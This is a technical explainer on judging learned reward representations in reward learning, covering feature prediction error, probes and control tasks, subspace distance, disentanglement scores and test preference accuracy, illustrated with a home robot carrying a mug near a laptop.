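# Judging a Learned Reward Representation: Recovery of Known Features and Transfer to New Tasks and Users

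## What a learned reward representation is and what it is for

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their choices, corrections or demonstrations. It is useful when the goal is too hard to write down as a formula. Many such systems first learn which aspects of behaviour people care about, then how much each aspect matters to a particular person or in a particular task. The result of the first step is a learned reward representation. Engineers reuse it for every later person and task, so a flaw in it affects all of them.

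*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a home robot that brings a mug of coffee to a table with a laptop on it. On some days the owner wants the mug kept low, because it is a favourite and would break if it slipped. On other days steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's sensors, and the owner wants the mug carried well above the table. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, but one holding only an espresso can go right beside it, which leaves the rest of the table free. Preferences vary from day to day and between owners, but height above the table and distance from the laptop matter throughout.

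### Rewards, features and weights

A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour a number, higher for what the person wants more. The behaviour, written x, may be a robot's path across a room or a language model's answer to a question. A feature is one measurable aspect of x that the reward may depend on, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. If φ(x) is the list of all the feature values of x, the simplest and most common model makes the reward a weighted sum of them:

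r(x) = w·φ(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …

The weights w are specific to one user or task, while φ is the same for everybody. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) applied this formula to driving, using staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions as features. Each driver in the study had a separate w.

When a trained network computes φ(x) from raw input such as joint positions or text, φ is called a representation or an embedding. The head is the small model that turns φ(x) into a reward for one task or user. In the formula above, the head is w, but some researchers use a small neural network instead.

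A learned representation rarely has one coordinate per feature. For example, a network might output two numbers, height plus distance from the laptop and height minus that distance. Half the difference between them is exactly the distance, so a head with suitable weights loses no information.

To find w, most of the systems discussed here ask people to compare. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that people are unreliable when they have to put precise numbers on their preferences. Saying which of two paths is better is easier. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to the reward:

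P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the robot can take one of two paths, and that height and distance from the laptop are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Path A is low and far from the laptop, with a height of 0.2 and a distance of 0.9. Path B is high and close, with a height of 0.8 and a distance of 0.3. On a day when the favourite mug is full, the owner's weights might be −1 for height and 2 for distance. Then r(A) = −0.2 + 1.8 = 1.6 and r(B) = −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2. The difference is 1.8, so the model predicts that the owner picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.8), about 86%. On the day of the hot meal and the espresso, the weights might be 1.5 and −0.5. The feature values are unchanged, but A now scores −0.15 and B scores 1.05, so the probability of A drops to 23%.

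The formula uses only the difference in reward between the two paths, so comparing paths that pass the laptop at the same distance gives no information about the weight on distance. The size of the weights also matters. Doubling both weights on the first day would raise the 86% to 97%, so larger weights describe a person who chooses more consistently.

### Learning the features first and the weights second

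In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) apply the two-stage scheme to language models. In the training stage, many raters compare pairs of responses, and the system learns one shared φ and a separate w for each rater. In the adaptation stage, the system freezes φ and fits only a new user's w. Fitting w is ordinary logistic regression, which is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The shared network in their experiments was a language model with about two billion parameters. In one version, a new user's w had 32 numbers, and 30 comparisons from a simulated user were enough to fit it well.

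The scheme is widely used. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes the same weighted sum for language models, with one set of weights for each type of person. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies the scheme to image generation, with two changes. The system alternates between the stages, fitting each user's weights and then updating the shared part. It also treats each user's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation, with a penalty that keeps the deviation small unless the user's own choices support a larger one.

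A large network could instead learn the reward directly from raw input, with no separate φ, but a handful of choices or demonstrations fits too many explanations. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who shows the robot once how to keep a cup away from the laptop. That demonstration is equally consistent with a preference for upright cups or curved paths. Ruling out these explanations takes a lot of varied data. Without it, the network may learn a spurious feature, one that correlates with the person's choices in the training data but does not cause them. A short list of good features excludes most of the wrong explanations in advance. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, add that demonstrations are a poor way to teach features because people give them to show how to do a task, not what matters in it.

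The drawback of this division is that no head can make up for a feature missing from φ. Suppose φ includes height but leaves out the laptop. Two paths at the same height, one directly over the laptop and one well clear of it, then have the same φ(x), so every head gives them the same reward. Collecting more comparisons from the owner or using a larger head will not fix this.

Researchers judge φ separately from any single reward because one reward, good or bad, is weak evidence about the features underneath it. If an owner never leaves a laptop on the table, a test on that owner's choices would find nothing wrong with the incomplete φ. If the robot predicts an owner's choices badly, φ may lack something, or the owner may have answered five questions in a hurry.

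However, the line between fixed features and changing weights is partly a modeling choice. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) considers a robot that works near a stove. Distance from the stove matters a great deal when it is hot and not at all when it is cold. This could be modeled as a larger weight on distance when the stove is hot. The paper instead treats the person's priorities (safety over speed, for instance) as constant and trains a network to reshape the feature itself, so that every distance yields the same value when the stove is off. With simulated users, this method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives with a tenth of the preference comparisons.

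That works only if the context appears in the robot's input. If nothing in the sensor data marks a mug as somebody's favourite, the weights have to change instead. So two designers could describe the same owner with different "true" features, which matters when a test compares φ with a list of them.

### Where representations come from

The oldest method is to write the features by hand. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) attempts to make this systematic. It starts from a written description of the task, derives measurable outcomes from the task's objectives, keeps a small subset, and then fits weights to people's preferences. The usual worry is that hand-written lists are too short. In 2021 Katz and colleagues used a neural network to add one learned feature to their four driving features, and predictions improved for 14 of 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%.

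The later paper *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) shows that adding features does not always fix a representation, which can also contain irrelevant features or features at the wrong level of generality, such as "laptop" where the owner means all electronics. Its method, FLEX, uses a language model to add, broaden or remove features after a remark like "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" In simulated tasks with a robot arm, a comparison method that could only add features did worse as corrections accumulated, in part because it added spurious features.

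People can also teach a robot one feature at a time. In the method of Bobu and colleagues, a person holds the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The person doesn't supply numbers and only has to ensure that the feature, here closeness to the laptop, decreases along the path. Each pair of positions on the path becomes a training comparison, so a movement recorded at 11 positions yields 55 comparisons. The method requires people to know their features and be able to demonstrate them one at a time. *SIRL* avoids this requirement by using similarity judgements, in which people only say which two of three paths are most alike.

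Learning φ from many users' preferences, as Barreto and colleagues do, requires even less of people, because they never have to explain their choices. But the training data must cover what later users will care about. If no rater cared about the laptop, nothing in the training leads the network to represent it. For robots that learn from many tasks, *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes this as replacing one burden with another, since designers must craft a set of training tasks instead of crafting features by hand.

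Finally, a network can learn φ from raw data without human labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, train a network to predict how a simulated robot's state will change from moment to moment. They then freeze the learned representation and fit one head for each group of like-minded users. Noisy human answers cannot damage the representation because they are not used to train it. But as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, unlabelled data does not directly indicate which features to keep. The features that help predict a robot's motion may not be the ones its owner cares about. After reviewing more than 100 robotics papers, Bobu and colleagues concluded in 2024 that closer agreement with people's own features generally requires more human effort.

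### Two questions about a representation

There are many ways to produce φ, so a developer needs a way to compare the results. Two recurring questions in the research are whether φ contains the features that people use and whether it makes new rewards easy to learn.

For the question of content, the 2024 review offers a formal definition. Let φ_H be the human's features and φ_R the robot's representation. The review scores their agreement as

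−min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ·dim(φ_R)

Here F is the linear map that best converts the robot's numbers into the human's, and the sum is the total squared error that remains across all situations. The last term subtracts a penalty for every extra dimension, to discourage irrelevant content. Feature prediction error (FPE), the usual practical measure, keeps only the error, computed by linear regression from a frozen φ to known features.

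The maps are deliberately restricted to linear ones because a useful φ has to represent the features in a form that a simple head can use. In *SIRL*'s simulated robot arm, the raw record of one path has 2,037 numbers, including the positions of the robot's joints and of the laptop. Distance from the laptop can be calculated from these numbers, but a system would need a complicated function and a lot of data to extract it.

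Answering the question about new rewards requires a different measure, test preference accuracy (TPA). TPA is the share of held-out comparisons that rewards learned on top of φ predict correctly, averaged over a set of test rewards.

The two measurements differ in what the experimenter has to know. Computing FPE requires the true value of every feature for every behaviour, and those values exist only where somebody has chosen the features. This is easy in simulation. Barreto and colleagues wrote 13 features of a text, such as its length and its number of adverbs, and defined each simulated user by whether they like or dislike each feature. This gives 8,192 possible users, and the features are known exactly because a program defines them.

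No such list exists for a real person. Barreto and colleagues remark that the features behind someone's choices are unknown, "in some cases to the person themself". Asking people does provide some information. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared people's accounts of how they had chosen with the process inferred from their choices. Across five studies, people were often highly accurate, but accuracy varied considerably between people. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, compared the weights that parents stated with the weights implied by their choices. In one sample, using one set instead of the other would have changed 16% of the decisions. Those parents also had seven named attributes to weigh, while an owner watching a robot arm has no list to start from.

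Studies with real participants often avoid the problem by supplying the features. *SIRL* described two features to its ten participants and assigned each of them a preference, and it acknowledges that this almost "engineered" their representation. The FLEX study likewise gave its 12 participants a preference for each task. In both studies, the known features are again the experimenter's own. Measuring how well φ supports new rewards requires only some choices set aside for testing, not a list of features, and anyone who can say which of two paths they prefer can provide those choices.

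## Testing whether the representation contains the known features

In *SIRL*, Bobu and colleagues tested for known features in two simulated worlds with four features each. The first is a small grid with two obstacles and a laptop. Its features are the distances to the three objects and the angle at which the robot holds its cup. The second has the robot arm, and the features there are the hand's height above the table, its horizontal distance from the laptop, its distance from a person, and the tilt of whatever it carries. The simulated person's preferences depend only on these features.

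### Computing feature prediction error

The calculation of feature prediction error (FPE) in *SIRL* has six steps:

1. Choose the true features, φ*₁ to φ*ₖ.
2. Sample many behaviours and compute every true feature for each one. For the arm, the sampling started from the shortest paths between 10,000 random pairs of start and goal positions, then bent each path at up to three random points.
3. Normalise the features, so that a distance in centimetres does not outweigh an angle in radians.
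4. Freeze the trained network and record its output φ(x) for every behaviour.
5. On 80% of the behaviours, fit a linear regression (the linear probe) from φ(x) to the true features.
6. On the remaining 20%, predict the features and average the squared errors.

In symbols,

FPE = (1/nk) Σ ‖Wφ(x) + b − φ*(x)‖²

The sum runs over the n held-out behaviours, and W and b are the slopes and intercepts from step 5. Without the division by k, the result is k times as large, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both divide by k or neither does.

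The regression needs to be tested on held-out behaviours because, with 2,037 inputs and 2,000 training paths, it could fit any training labels exactly, even random ones. The network also needs to stay frozen. If it kept training during the test, it could learn the features then, and the score would measure a different network from the one under evaluation.

### Comparing the error with the variance

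An FPE of 0.02 sounds small, but that depends on how much the feature varies. The simplest possible prediction is to give every behaviour the feature's average value. The mean squared error of that constant prediction is the feature's variance, so the share of the variance that the probe explains is

R² = 1 − error / variance

For a feature with a variance of 0.04, a mean squared error of 0.02 gives R² = 1 − 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, so the probe explains half the variance. If the feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is about 0.083, and a probe with the same error explains 76% of it. If the variance is 0.01, a probe with that error does worse than always predicting the feature's mean.

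Averaging over features can also hide the complete absence of one feature. Suppose four features each have a variance of 0.04, and a representation recovers three of them perfectly but contains nothing about the fourth, the laptop. Its FPE is 0.04/4 = 0.01. A second representation that recovers 75% of the variance in every feature also has an FPE of 0.01. An owner who cares only about the laptop could get some use out of the second representation but none out of the first. Reporting R² for each feature separately is therefore better. Scaling each feature to a variance of 1 in step 3 makes this easy, because each feature's error is then 1 − R².

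### What the probe cannot detect

Mixing the features with an invertible linear map does not change FPE. If a network outputs Aφ(x) instead of φ(x), where A is an invertible matrix, the regression finds WA⁻¹ instead of W and makes the same predictions. The earlier network that outputs height plus distance and height minus distance therefore gets a perfect score.

However, a head has to undo the mixing with far less data than the probe. Suppose a representation contains the distance from the laptop, but at a thousandth of the scale of its other features. With thousands of examples, the probe learns to multiply the distance by 1,000, and the FPE is perfect. A head for a new user may have only 30 comparisons, and developers usually penalise large weights when there is so little data. The penalty keeps the weight on the distance small, so the learned reward hardly depends on it.

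Extra dimensions cause a similar problem, because FPE does not measure how many examples a new head needs. Suppose a network outputs the four true features and 100 random numbers. A probe trained on 8,000 examples gives the random numbers weights close to zero, so they barely change the FPE. But a head fitted to 30 comparisons could reproduce all 30 answers from the random numbers alone.

FPE also gives all features equal importance. On the day the favourite mug was full, the owner in the earlier example had a weight of −1 on height and 2 on distance from the laptop. A feature's contribution to the mean squared error of the reward is its own mean squared error times the square of its weight. A mean squared error of 0.02 therefore adds 0.02 to the reward's error if it is in height and 0.08 if it is in distance. For this owner, two representations with the same FPE could differ fourfold in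 the error of the reward.

Finally, a good score may come from a spurious feature. Suppose a cup stands next to the laptop in most of the sampled scenes, so the distances to the two objects have a correlation of 0.9. A representation that contains only the distance from the cup then explains 81% of the variance in distance from the laptop. Holding out 20% of the paths doesn't expose this, because the cup is usually next to the laptop in those scenes too. The test has to include scenes where the two objects are apart.

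### Raw input and random networks as controls

A representation should at least outperform a constant prediction. A second control is the raw input, which can score surprisingly well because some features are almost explicit in it. In their 2022 feature-teaching experiments, Bobu and colleagues defined height as the vertical coordinate of the robot's hand minus that of the table. They defined tilt by the direction the hand points, which is a linear function of the numbers that record its rotation. A linear probe can recover both features from the raw input without any representation learning. Horizontal distance from the laptop is harder to recover because it involves squares and a square root.

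A learned representation can match the known features no better than the raw input does. In their 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues reanalysed data from the simulated arm, including an embedding from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns without human labels by compressing its input and reconstructing it. This embedding matched the features about as well as the raw input did, or slightly worse. It did better in the simpler grid world. Raw input can score well without being a good representation, since a linear head on it would have 2,037 weights to learn. Its score is still useful as a baseline for judging which features were recovered because of training.

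A third control is a random embedding, the output of an untrained network with the same architecture. Even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) points out that random networks cannot overfit or learn spurious correlations. This makes them harder to beat than one might expect, and in *SIRL* one trained representation did worse than the random one. The random network should have as many outputs as the trained one. A random linear layer as wide as its input is almost certainly invertible, so a probe on it would do exactly as well as one on the raw input.

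### Control tasks

Control tasks test whether the probe is flexible enough to learn the answers by itself, whereas the controls so far test the representation. The idea comes from language research. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the internal representation of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

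| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well on the real task, but the large network does nearly as well on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Considering selectivity can also change which representation looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify individual words.

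*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal probe just memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity was misleading. Its probing method scored 74.48% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. A representation that encodes the word's identity also makes those tags easier to learn.

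*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures description length, the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the representation. The count includes the bits used to describe or train the probe, so a probe that memorises gets a worse score even if its accuracy is high. Unlike selectivity, this method does not need careful tuning of probe size.

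Control tasks remain in use despite the objections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI systems, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to data that has no repeating items like words. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's chain of reasoning lead to success when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction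 scores 1.

The first of these controls would be easy to apply to robots. If the laptop stands in only ten places across the sampled scenes, an experimenter could assign each place a random number and train the probe to predict it. A probe that succeeds can identify the places, so it may have memorised typical distances for each one. This risk is small for a linear probe on six outputs, which has only seven parameters per feature. It is much larger for a neural-network probe or a linear probe on thousands of raw inputs.

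### Charging for extra dimensions

None of these controls penalises superfluous content, but the 2024 review's formal objective, given earlier, does. It subtracts the recovery error from the score, plus λ for each dimension of the representation. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much an extra dimension must reduce the recovery error to improve the score.

In its own comparisons, the review set λ to 0.0001, which gives an embedding with six outputs a penalty of 0.0006 and a raw record of 2,037 numbers a penalty of about 0.204. Suppose there are four true features, each with a variance of 0.04, and the error is averaged over behaviours. A representation with a single constant output then has an error of 0.16 and a total score of about −0.16. Raw input would score about −0.204 even if it allowed perfect recovery, so the constant would score higher despite containing no information.

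The objective as written sums the error over all situations instead of averaging it. With 10,000 situations, the constant's error becomes 1,600 while the raw input's penalty is still 0.204, so the dimension penalty hardly matters. A value of λ therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the number of situations, and anyone using the objective should average the error first.

The number of dimensions is also a crude measure of irrelevant content. A second copy of the height adds as much to the count as a spurious feature, although it is far less likely to cause errors in a head. What counts as irrelevant also depends on whose features the representation is compared with. For several people, the review suggests taking the union of everybody's features, so a feature that only one person uses becomes part of the target for all of them.

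### Distance between subspaces

Theoretical work on shared representations often uses a stricter measure than FPE. It applies when the features are linear functions of the raw input, so that each feature corresponds to a direction in the input space and a set of features spans a subspace. Let the columns of B* be perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the true features, and let B̂ be the same for the learned ones. The distance between the subspaces is

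‖(I − B̂B̂ᵀ)B*‖

The expression in brackets removes the part of any true direction that the learned features cover, and the norm gives the size of the largest remainder. This equals the sine of the largest angle between the two subspaces. It is 0 if the learned features cover all the true ones and 1 if they miss some true direction completely.

For example, suppose the raw input consists of height, distance from the laptop and speed, which are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. The true features are height and distance from the laptop. The network has learned height and an equal mixture of distance from the laptop and speed. The mixture is at 45 degrees to the true laptop-distance feature, so the subspace distance is sin 45° ≈ 0.71. Its square, 0.5, is the share of the variance in distance from the laptop that a linear probe would fail to explain.

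FPE averages over the features, whereas the subspace distance depends only on the worst-covered combination of them. The representation that recovered three features and missed the laptop had an FPE of 0.01, which seemed good, but its subspace distance would be 1, the worst possible. Swapping B* and B̂ in the formula tests for superfluous content by measuring how far the learned features extend beyond the true ones. For features that are not linear in the input, researchers can compare the lists of values that the true and learned features take over the same set of behaviours. The cosines of the angles are then called canonical correlations.

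### Disentanglement scores

Unlike FPE and subspace distance, disentanglement scores penalise linear mixing, because they measure whether each coordinate of the representation corresponds to one feature. DCI, a common set of three scores, uses a predictor for each feature and a table of how much each prediction relies on each coordinate. *Disentanglement* is high if each coordinate is important for only one feature. *Completeness* is high if each feature relies on only one coordinate. *Informativeness* is the accuracy of the predictions, so it is close to what FPE measures.

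The mutual information gap (MIG) does not need a predictor. For each feature, it finds the two coordinates that have the highest mutual information with that feature, subtracts the lower value from the higher, and divides the result by the feature's entropy. The final score is the average over features.

The measures can give very different results for the same network. The network that outputs height plus distance and height minus distance has an FPE of zero, but its disentanglement and completeness are zero, the lowest possible scores, because each output is equally important for both features. If height and distance are independent and evenly spread over the same range, its MIG is zero too. MIG is also zero for a network that outputs height twice and distance twice, even though none of its outputs mixes the two features.

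This matters for reward learning only if disentangled representations make later learning easier. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) trained more than 12,000 models and found no sign that higher disentanglement reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. It also proved that learning disentangled features from unlabelled data is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the model. For robots, the 2024 review attributes most matches between disentangled factors and human concepts to spurious correlations.

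Later work suggests that the answer depends on the head. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, found that disentangled representations improve generalisation when each task's predictor is sparse, meaning that it uses only a few coordinates. An ordinary linear head, with or without the usual penalty on the squares of its weights, performs exactly the same after any rotation of the representation, so it gains nothing from having one feature per coordinate. A sparse head does gain, because it can use fewer weights. For an owner who cares only about the laptop, it needs one non-zero weight if distance has its own coordinate, but might need six if the network spreads distance over six coordinates. A disentanglement score is therefore worth reporting when the heads are sparse or when people need to read the coordinates, but it has little bearing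 on an ordinary linear head.

### Testing features that people teach one at a time

When a person teaches a robot one feature at a time, the experimenter knows which output should match which feature, so no probe is necessary. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, ran such a test for FERL, the method of teaching by guided arm movements described earlier. An expert taught a real robot arm six features:

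- height above the table
- the tilt of a coffee cup
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop that stands in a new place during the test
- closeness to a person, with a zone that extends three times as far in front as to the side
- closeness to either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, to the line between them

The expert recorded 20 movements for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the pair of objects. The researchers trained a small neural network on part of these recordings and compared its output with the true feature at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any recorded movement. They repeated this ten times with different recordings. They then divided the error by the average error of an untrained random network, so a score of 1 means the trained network did no better than a random one.

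The networks did much better than random. Four movements were enough for height and for closeness to the laptop. The feature involving a pair of objects took more, and with ten movements the network had learned its general shape but not its details. Part of the problem was irrelevant input. When the researchers cut the input from 27 coordinates to the nine that mattered, the network learned the details as well. Adding the hand's orientation to the input made the results clearly worse for closeness to a person and for the moved laptop.

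The 2022 version added a study in which 12 people, all with technical backgrounds, used a mouse to move a simulated arm. Each person gave ten movements for each of three features. The features they taught had far smaller errors than random networks (p < 0.0001). The difference from features taught by experts in the same simulator was not statistically significant (p = 0.0964), but with only 12 participants this is weak evidence that the two groups taught equally well. According to the paper, novices can be expected to do somewhat worse.

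Random networks are easy to beat on some of these features. Closeness to the laptop, for example, is zero everywhere except within 30 centimetres of it. Suppose this zone covers a ninth of the area within reach, and the feature rises steadily from 0 at its edge to 1 at its centre. A network that always outputs zero then has a mean squared error of about 0.019, while one that outputs random values between 0 and 1 has an error of about 0.31. On FERL's scale, the network that always outputs zero would score 0.06, which looks excellent even though it has learned nothing about the laptop. The published maps of the learned features do show a peak over the laptop, so FERL learned more than this, but the normalised error alone could not have shown that. A constant prediction would have been a useful extra control.

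Direct comparison is also stricter than a probe in one respect. FERL learns mainly from the order of positions along a movement, which doesn't fix the exact shape of the feature. Suppose the true values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the network outputs their squares. Every pair of positions is in the right order, but the mean squared error is 0.033, which leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. A linear probe, which can rescale the output, would leave only about 6% unexplained.

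Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) address both problems in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* by reporting three measures for each feature: the mean squared error; a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values; and a score for how well the feature picks out the high-cost area, where its true value is at least 0.4. A network that always outputs zero would fail the last two.

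Ngui and colleagues also test for spurious features. When the laptop was the only object that mattered and nothing stood next to it, FERL and three newer models all learned the feature from robot movements. Ngui and colleagues then placed a cup beside the laptop during teaching and moved the laptop before the test. None of the four models had linked the feature to the laptop, and all predicted high values near where the laptop and cup had been. This error would not have been visible if the objects had stayed in their original places.

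The remedy was to teach by having the robot repeat the same motion while the person moves the objects. With these examples, one of the new models learned a feature close to the true one, but FERL still could not connect the feature to the laptop.

A learned feature can also be accurate on average but unreliable when a robot uses it to choose an action. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (2021) taught a robot spatial relations between objects. After 200 demonstrations, the learned concepts classified at least 80% of the test examples correctly. But when the robot used them to choose where to put an object, the position satisfied the true concept only a little more than half the time. A search for the best position favours places where the learned feature is too high, and a random test sample may contain few of these.

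## Testing whether the representation helps to learn new tasks

The owner of a home robot wants it to learn a new preference after a few questions. Test preference accuracy (TPA) measures how well a representation supports this, without reference to the features it contains.

### Computing test preference accuracy

An experimenter first draws test rewards that played no part in training φ. For SIRL in 2023, Bobu and colleagues drew 20, each a random weighting of the four known features. For each reward, a simulated person compares pairs of paths, and the experimenter sets aside a fifth of these comparisons. The next step is to fit a new head on φ to M of the remaining comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry model. The score for that reward is the share of the set-aside pairs in which the learned reward is higher for the path that the person preferred. Averaging over the test rewards gives

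TPA(M) = (1/K) Σₖ (1/Nₖ) Σ 1[r̂ₖ(A) > r̂ₖ(B)]

K is the number of test rewards, and Nₖ is the number of held-out pairs for reward k. In each pair, A is the preferred path and B is the other. The learned reward is r̂ₖ. The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so guessing scores 50%. Repeating the procedure for several values of M gives a learning curve, which for SIRL ran from 10 to 190 comparisons.

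At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error for a single reward is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 held-out pairs and about 7 with 30. Adding pairs does not reduce the error that comes from sampling only a few rewards. If accuracy varies between rewards with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average over ten rewards still has a standard error of about 3 points.

### Choosing the test rewards

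Random weightings are easy to generate but may not resemble anything people want. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) uses simulated bodies with names such as Walk and Run. It samples 32 rewards to train some of the methods it compares and another 16 to test all of them. Each reward is a random weighting of the numbers that describe the body's next state. The paper warns that a good score shows only that a model can choose the best first action for an unseen reward of this form. A good score is not evidence that the model can make the body walk or run.

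The choice of test rewards also determines how much a missing feature costs. Suppose φ contains height, tilt and distance from a person exactly, but nothing about the laptop. Suppose also that the features are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. If ρ is the correlation between the true reward and the best reward that a head can build on φ, the accuracy is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

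The accuracy of the same φ can range from 50% to 100%, depending on the test reward. It is 100% for a reward that ignores the laptop and 50% for one that depends only on the laptop. For a reward that gives all four features weights of the same size, ρ is √(3/4), or about 0.87, and the accuracy is 83%.

Held-out rewards are also not always new. In the experiments on calibrated features described below, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues gave each of three features a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, which allows 125 combinations. But weights of 0.5 on every feature give the same ranking of behaviours as weights of 1. Only 98 different rankings remain after counting such multiples once and leaving out the reward that is zero everywhere. Half of these are the reverse of the other half, and a linear head can reverse a ranking by changing the sign of its weights. A random split can therefore put nearly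 the same reward in both training and test. A harder test would keep one feature out of every training reward and include it in the test rewards.

### The size of the head and the number of comparisons

In SIRL's robot-arm experiments, φ had six outputs, and the head had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, giving it just over a million parameters. A linear head on the same φ has six weights. A large head can extract a feature that φ encodes in a complicated way, so a good score with it is weaker evidence that φ represents the features simply. It can also fit ten comparisons in many ways, which Bobu and colleagues limited by penalising large rewards. When two representations are tested with different heads, some of the difference in TPA may come from the heads.

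The number of comparisons can reverse the result. Take two invented representations. A consists of three numbers and lacks the laptop. B consists of 40 numbers that cover all four features along with a lot of irrelevant detail. Their learning curves might look like this:

| Comparisons (M) | TPA of A | TPA of B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 57% |
| 10 | 74% | 63% |
| 20 | 79% | 71% |
| 50 | 82% | 81% |
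| 100 | 83% | 88% |
| 200 | 83% | 93% |

A has only three weights to learn, so it improves quickly, but it levels off at the 83% calculated above. B starts slowly because its head has to learn which of 40 numbers are useful. The curves cross soon after 50 comparisons. A is the better choice for an owner who will answer ten questions, and B for a company that can collect 200 comparisons per task. Averaging over the curve doesn't settle which is better, because A has the higher mean over all six rows (78% against 76%), but B has the higher mean without the first two (83% against 82%).

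Curves like these occur with real data. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compared three representations of handwritten digits: raw pixels, the output of a variational autoencoder and the output of a network trained to classify small photographs. With 60 labelled examples, the autoencoder had the lowest prediction loss (0.70, against 0.88 for the photograph network and 1.54 for the pixels). With 31,936 examples, it had the highest (0.13, against 0.05 for the photograph network and 0.10 for the pixels).

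Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the highest loss acceptable for a task, ε, and counting the examples needed to reach it. They call this count the ε sample complexity. For a loss of 0.1, the photograph network needed 3,395 examples and the pixels needed all 31,936. The autoencoder never reached that loss, so the method gives only a lower bound for it. These results are more informative than a ranking based on 60 examples, when none of the three was good enough to use.

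Which method needs fewer comparisons still depends on the target accuracy. In the invented example, A reaches 80% after about 30 comparisons and B after about 47. B reaches 90% after between 100 and 200 comparisons, but A never does, however many it is given. A claim that one method needs "ten times fewer comparisons" than another is therefore incomplete without the accuracy at which it holds.

### Frozen and retrained representations

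The experimenter can freeze φ and fit only the head, or also update φ using the new comparisons. Updating φ often raises TPA, but it can hide a poor representation.

Suppose again that φ contains no information about the laptop. With φ frozen, accuracy on pairs of paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop stays at 50% for every M. If the network can keep training during the test, it can learn this distance from the raw input, which includes the laptop's position, given enough comparisons. The final score may then be high even though φ initially lacked this information and each new owner would have to teach the robot about laptops again.

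As a control, the experimenter retrains a random network on the same comparisons. If it does as well as the pre-trained network, pre-training has not helped. The experimenter can also compare the frozen and retrained versions of one network. If the retrained version does much better, φ lacks something the new rewards depend on, or contains it in a form that the head cannot use.

In their 2023 experiments, Bobu and colleagues found that SIRL performed better with its representation frozen, while all the other methods performed better with theirs retrained. They reported the better version of each method. This is a fair way to choose a method for a robot, and it shows the competitors at their best. But the resulting curves compare a frozen representation with others that kept learning during the test, so they don't directly show which representation was best before the test.

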